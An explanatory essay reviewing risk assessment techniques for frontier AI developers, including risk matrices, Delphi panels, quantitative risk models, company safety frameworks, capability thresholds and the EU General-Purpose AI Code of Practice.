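The technique can expose contradictions in people's beliefs. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a rival's release this year at 50%, the chance of new funding for the rival at 60%, and the chance of a release given new funding at 90%. The last two estimates imply a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of both funding and a release, which can't be higher than the 50% chance of a release overall. Removing such contradictions might improve forecasts, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, and Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy. The exercise can also take several months. They still suggest it for particularly important decisions, starting with a group of the company's own experts.

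Checklists suit decisions that are too small and frequent to justify a panel. For example, a researcher choosing a project might have to answer how much it would advance AI capabilities and how much it would advance safety. The checklist can include rules, such as consulting management after a certain answer, or the risk team can review every completed checklist. Checklists spread the work of risk evaluation across the company, which matters more as the company grows. However, busy employees may tick the boxes without thinking. Closed questions also miss dangers that nobody foresaw, while open questions require more expertise to answer.

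### What a risk matrix can get wrong

Koessler and Schuett recommend the risk matrix most strongly. It is a table with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. Each axis usually has three to five levels, and each cell has a priority. A company places its risks in the cells and may attach rules to the priorities, such as that it must always act on risks with the highest likelihood and consequence. The table is easy to read and can also include financial or legal risks.

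A small example shows the drawback. Let both axes run from 0 to 1 and divide each at 0.5 into low and high. A risk that is low on both axes has low priority, a risk that is high on one has medium priority, and a risk that is high on both has high priority. Now compare two invented risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Consequence | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.48 | 0.48 | Low | 0.230 |
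| Model theft | 0.05 | 0.90 | Medium | 0.045 |

Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by consequence. The data leak's expected loss is about five times the theft's, but a company following the matrix would deal with the theft first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar reversal for environmental hazards such as fuel leakage.

Such reversals are possible for most pairs of risks. This matrix is certain to rank two risks correctly by expected loss only when one is high priority and the other is low priority. If risks are equally likely to fall anywhere on the square, that covers one pair in eight. Talbot (2018) defends matrices but lists limitations identified by the risk analyst Tony Cox, including that they can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, also observed that many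 organisations had adopted matrices although little research tested whether they improve decisions. Talbot points out that Cox still concluded that people should use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

A company may still want to put the theft first, because it cares more about catastrophes than expected loss implies. Koessler and Schuett suggest this kind of weighting. They would add "global" as the highest level of consequence and rank a global risk of middling likelihood above a major risk of the highest likelihood. This is a reasonable policy, but a company should know how strong a preference it is expressing. In the example, the theft ranks first only if the company treats a doubling of the consequence as at least twelve times as bad.

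The example also assumes that a consequence of 0.9 is almost twice as bad as one of 0.48, which may be the wrong scale for catastrophes. If 0 stood for a loss of $10,000 and each step of 0.1 multiplied the loss by ten, the data leak would cost about $630 million and the theft $10 trillion. The expected losses would then be about $300 million and $500 billion, so the matrix would rank the two risks correctly.

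On this scale, however, the high-consequence half runs from $1 billion to $100 trillion. Nearly all the risks that worry Koessler and Schuett would fall in the same cell, with high consequence and low likelihood, whether the likelihood was 40% or 0.001%. More levels would help only if someone could estimate the likelihoods well enough to use them. Ratings also depend on how finely a company divides its risks. A company would rate a risk with a likelihood of 0.6 as high, but if it split that risk into six routes with a likelihood of 0.1 each, it would rate each route as low. Koessler and Schuett therefore want companies to describe all risks in similar detail.

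When likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, mainly by checking whether safeguards exist and how well they work. A company can do this with bow ties and STPA, without predicting what terrorists or rivals will do. But vulnerability is only part of likelihood. Two equally weak safeguards get the same rating even if hundreds of people are trying to get past one and nobody is interested in the other. The company still needs some idea of who might try, or it could spend heavily on preventing attacks that nobody wants to make.

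### The dispute over numbers

Despite their preference for qualitative techniques, Koessler and Schuett wanted companies at least to attempt numbers. Researchers have since gone a good deal further.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide a risk such as cyberattacks into four quantities and multiply them. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. If AI triples the success rate and doubles the number of attempts, the expected damage rises to $600 million. (These numbers are invented.)

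To produce numerical estimates, Murray and colleagues first use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then show experts tasks of increasing difficulty from a standard test of AI models. For each task, the experts estimate how likely an attack would be to succeed if the attackers had a model that could solve that task but nothing much harder. In a modified Delphi procedure, the experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Superforecasters question the experts' reasons during the discussion, which is a practical way to combine forecasting skill with subject expertise.

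Murray and colleagues combine the answers with fault trees and event trees in a Bayesian network, and use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the range of possible results. They chose Bayesian networks because these can represent dependence between events and be updated with new evidence. Koessler and Schuett had set aside all four methods. They thought Bayesian networks were too similar to cross-impact analysis, which they believed handles more complex interactions.

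In a small test, Murray and colleagues secretly altered 3 of 12 probabilities before an expert reviewed them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in cybersecurity, a field with plenty of past attacks to compare against. A single risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from experts who are hard to find. The team has tried replacing them with language models, whose estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. A more serious problem for catastrophic risks is that, according to Murray and colleagues, the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events account for much of the harm. They advise modelling such events separately.

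Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take a less precise approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Engineers can calculate the risk of a power grid from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system may fail in new ways. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down their evidence and assumptions. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does.

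Even broad bands may imply too much precision. If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, their product is 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 30,000. Real disagreements have been larger. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of attempts to quantify threats to humanity's survival, describes two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same simple model. Beard and colleagues still saw a place for numbers, but wanted more use of the Delphi technique and similar methods, and less reliance on poorly made estimates.

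*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), is the most recent list of difficulties. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include Murray and Wisakanto, who build these models. There is no agreement on which methods are the state of the art, or on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits a given risk. If two teams model the same risk differently, their results are hard to compare. Most models assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified, but dropping the assumption quickly becomes laborious because 5 quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and 10 quantities form 45.

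The evidence used in the risk models is also weak. Tests of AI models can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports often don't say whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers begin to use AI routinely, it will become harder to know what they could have done without it, so the baseline that Murray and colleagues start from will gradually disappear.

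Murray and colleagues' best argument for numerical estimates is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage hardly changes, its builders know to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significantly more" damage is much harder to refute. Estimates of harms that recur every year can be corrected this way, but estimates of a first catastrophe cannot, so a company can probably defend nothing more precise than a wide range, with its reasons stated.

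## What developers and official bodies have taken up

Since 2023, many of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommended have appeared in expert reviews of AI risk management. There is much less public evidence that AI developers use them.

The most prominent review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its tables of example methods include seven of the ten techniques. They omit causal mapping and cross-impact analysis, and cover checklists only in the form of impact assessments, which *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* treats as one kind of checklist.

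| Technique | Use for AI that Bengio and colleagues mention |
|---|---|
| Fishbone diagram | Researchers have proposed it for analysing AI incidents |
| Risk taxonomies | Several cover general-purpose AI |
| Scenario planning | Researchers have explored the effects of AI models with it |
| Delphi technique | Researchers have explored possible futures with advanced AI |
| Bow tie | None |
| STPA | Published studies have applied it to AI systems |
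| Risk matrix | Some developers include a basic one in their published policies |

Only the entry on risk matrices mentions use by developers of general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues explain the bow tie method and cite Koessler and Schuett, but this doesn't show that anyone has followed their suggestion to use it.

Bengio and colleagues present the tables as a description of current practice, make no policy recommendations, and warn that some methods will not suit every developer. The tables are also not entirely independent of the people who proposed the techniques. Two of the three chapter leads, Malcolm Murray and Ben Bucknall, gave feedback on Koessler and Schuett's paper in 2023, and Rismani, who led the trial of STPA on image generators, was one of the core writers.

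In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite Koessler and Schuett's paper in support of fishbone diagrams and taxonomies. They repeat its warnings that fishbone diagrams handle competition between companies badly and that taxonomies can look more complete than they are, but they do not test either technique. They list finding risks that arise from complex interactions as an open problem, and they think existing techniques capture these risks poorly.

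### What companies have published

Companies' safety frameworks are the main public evidence of what they do. These policies describe how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025.

NVIDIA's 2025 framework, the one Bengio and colleagues cite for risk matrices, comes closest to what Koessler and Schuett had in mind. It links five levels of risk to rules about who must act. At the two lowest levels, engineers only document their test results. At the fourth, they should complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from the head of the business unit. At the fifth, an independent committee must approve the assessment. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, also rates risks by likelihood and severity,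 on a scale from low to very high.

Other companies do similar work under different names. Meta and Anthropic both describe threat modelling, which originally meant looking for threats to a computer system. In AI it can also mean working out how a model might harm the public, which Ziosi and colleagues note resembles scenario analysis. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 called for combinations of attackers, attack pathways, types of harm and the model capabilities that limit an attack. A fault tree or the left side of a bow tie contains much the same elements, so searching for the names of the ten techniques would miss some of the reasoning behind them.

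Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is an even closer match. The company looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. This closely resembles looking for a minimal cut set in a fault tree.

A fault tree can have several minimal cut sets. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that there may be no single minimal set of capabilities. They think a model could enable someone to engineer a pathogen if it had enough practical knowledge of biology, could learn new skills well enough, or was good enough at long-term planning and delegation. A fault tree would join these three with OR. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two, and drawing the tree would make the mistake easier to spot.

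None of this shows how often companies use the techniques internally. Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some AGI companies used some of them. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers have little access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. A company may have dozens of bow tie analyses that it keeps secret for security reasons.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk

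Safety frameworks rely mainly on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under a typical rule, a company must strengthen its security and monitor use more closely if a model could meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two thresholds for each type of dangerous capability. The company requires safeguards at the "high" threshold, and at the "critical" threshold it halts further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

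Model evaluations have affected companies' decisions. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The public evidence of influence is stronger for evaluations than for any of the ten techniques. Koessler and Schuett left evaluations out of their review because it covered techniques from other industries, but they told companies to use them as well.

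The weakness of a capability threshold is that capability is only one part of risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can help a novice make a pathogen and that one user in ten million would try to use it for this each year. The company should expect 0.0001 attempts a year if it gives 1,000 people access, and 10 if it gives 100 million people access. The capability evaluation gives the same result in both cases, although the second release is 100,000 times as risky. Vetting the 1,000 users could make the difference even larger.

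Ziosi and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. They write that capability thresholds often neglect the circumstances in which people use a model, including who might want to misuse it. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because the company has not tied them to a particular way harm could happen. A bow tie or fault tree would provide that connection, with the evaluation as one input.

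Some companies instead judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, risk can grow without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, then after ten models the risk can reach about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰), even though every release passed the test.

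### The European code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer than any safety framework to requiring the kind of analysis that Koessler and Schuett recommended. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code provides for risk modelling, which means analysing how a risk could lead to actual harm. Developers must also estimate the risk, but they can do so in words or numbers and use formats such as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. One company could therefore write "probability: unlikely, impact: high", while another gave a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. Both would meet the requirement, but it would be hard to tell which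 company was taking the greater risk.

The Code is stricter about how companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, for safeguards that people get around, and for improvements to the model after the assessment. For example, a company that considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of test tasks might act at 40%, because users may later find better ways to prompt it. The Code also requires monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, independent outside assessors.

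A company can use a risk matrix to meet the Code's requirements, but it does not have to. The Code gives companies a stronger reason to use such techniques than a table of examples does. In February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell how the new legal requirements would affect practice.

### The missing probabilities

Collman and colleagues wrote their criticism for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that none of the five had a process for estimating how likely the company was to overlook a dangerous capability, fail to detect one in testing, or lack adequate safeguards for it. The frameworks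 also had no process for estimating how much risk would remain after all available safeguards.

The probability of failing to detect a capability matters because a model may later do things that it failed to do in a test. Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 10% of the time, and a company tests five models that all have it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A framework that treats every negative result as correct ignores this risk. The Code's safety margin partly addresses it, but a company can't choose a sensible margin without some idea of how often its tests miss capabilities.

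Companies have since updated several of these frameworks, but the main complaint still held in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks typically had no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike policies in aviation and nuclear power. xAI and the coding company Magic did set numerical thresholds, but these were scores on capability tests. A 60% score on a test of hacking skill, for example, doesn't measure the probability of a serious cyberattack.

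A company could object that invented probabilities give a false sense of precision. Collman and colleagues answer that an estimate should show its uncertainty, and that a published guess at least gives other people something to dispute. They would also accept companies showing their estimates privately to auditors and regulators with the skill to judge them and the power to stop dangerous work.

Their inference that gaps in the frameworks reflect real gaps in the companies' plans is less secure. They believe this partly because an honest estimate would discourage investors and attract regulators. That motive is plausible, but a company that had made careful estimates and kept them confidential could have published the same framework.

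Part of the criticism applies to the ten techniques too. Collman and colleagues distinguish the total risk from the risks that a company has listed. A company could use fishbone diagrams, bow ties and risk matrices diligently and still have no estimate for dangers that nobody had thought of. Typologies help to fill gaps in the list, but they can't show that no gaps remain. A Delphi panel could at least estimate the chance of a catastrophe from an unlisted cause, although it would have little evidence to use. The petroleum industry learns about unlisted risks by investigating accidents and near misses, which works only if the first accident is survivable.

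Collman and colleagues also point to a problem that no assessment technique can solve. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training if necessary, but the company later removed this commitment. Without such preparations, a company that found an unacceptable risk would be under much more pressure to explain it away.

### What the authors did next

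Koessler and Schuett left open how much risk a company should accept in 2023, but took up the question with Markus Anderljung in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Ziosi and colleagues take two examples from that paper. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure every 100 years on average. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and Schuett had left this principle off their 2023 list of techniques.

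AI companies can't simply copy such limits, because they can't yet measure their risks well enough to know whether those risks are below the limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as one of several that offer a compromise, in which companies keep capability thresholds but base them on risk tiers and modelled scenarios. They still consider tying the limits to actual harm an open problem.

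Koessler and Schuett had briefly suggested that an internal audit team could check whether risk assessment was being done properly. Schuett made the full case for such a team in a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article, "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function". He also co-wrote a 2025 paper on outside reviews of whether companies comply with their own frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, such reviews were still rare in early 2026, partly because the frameworks were new and little information about compliance was public.

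Koessler and Schuett also both worked on safety cases, which were not among the paper's ten techniques. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is a clear sign of uptake. It allowed a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels to go on general release only after a governance body had judged its safety case adequate. This gave assessment a formal role in the release decision, as Koessler and Schuett had wanted. A bow tie or STPA analysis could supply part of the evidence for a safety case.

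In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good risk management and can be held accountable if they don't.
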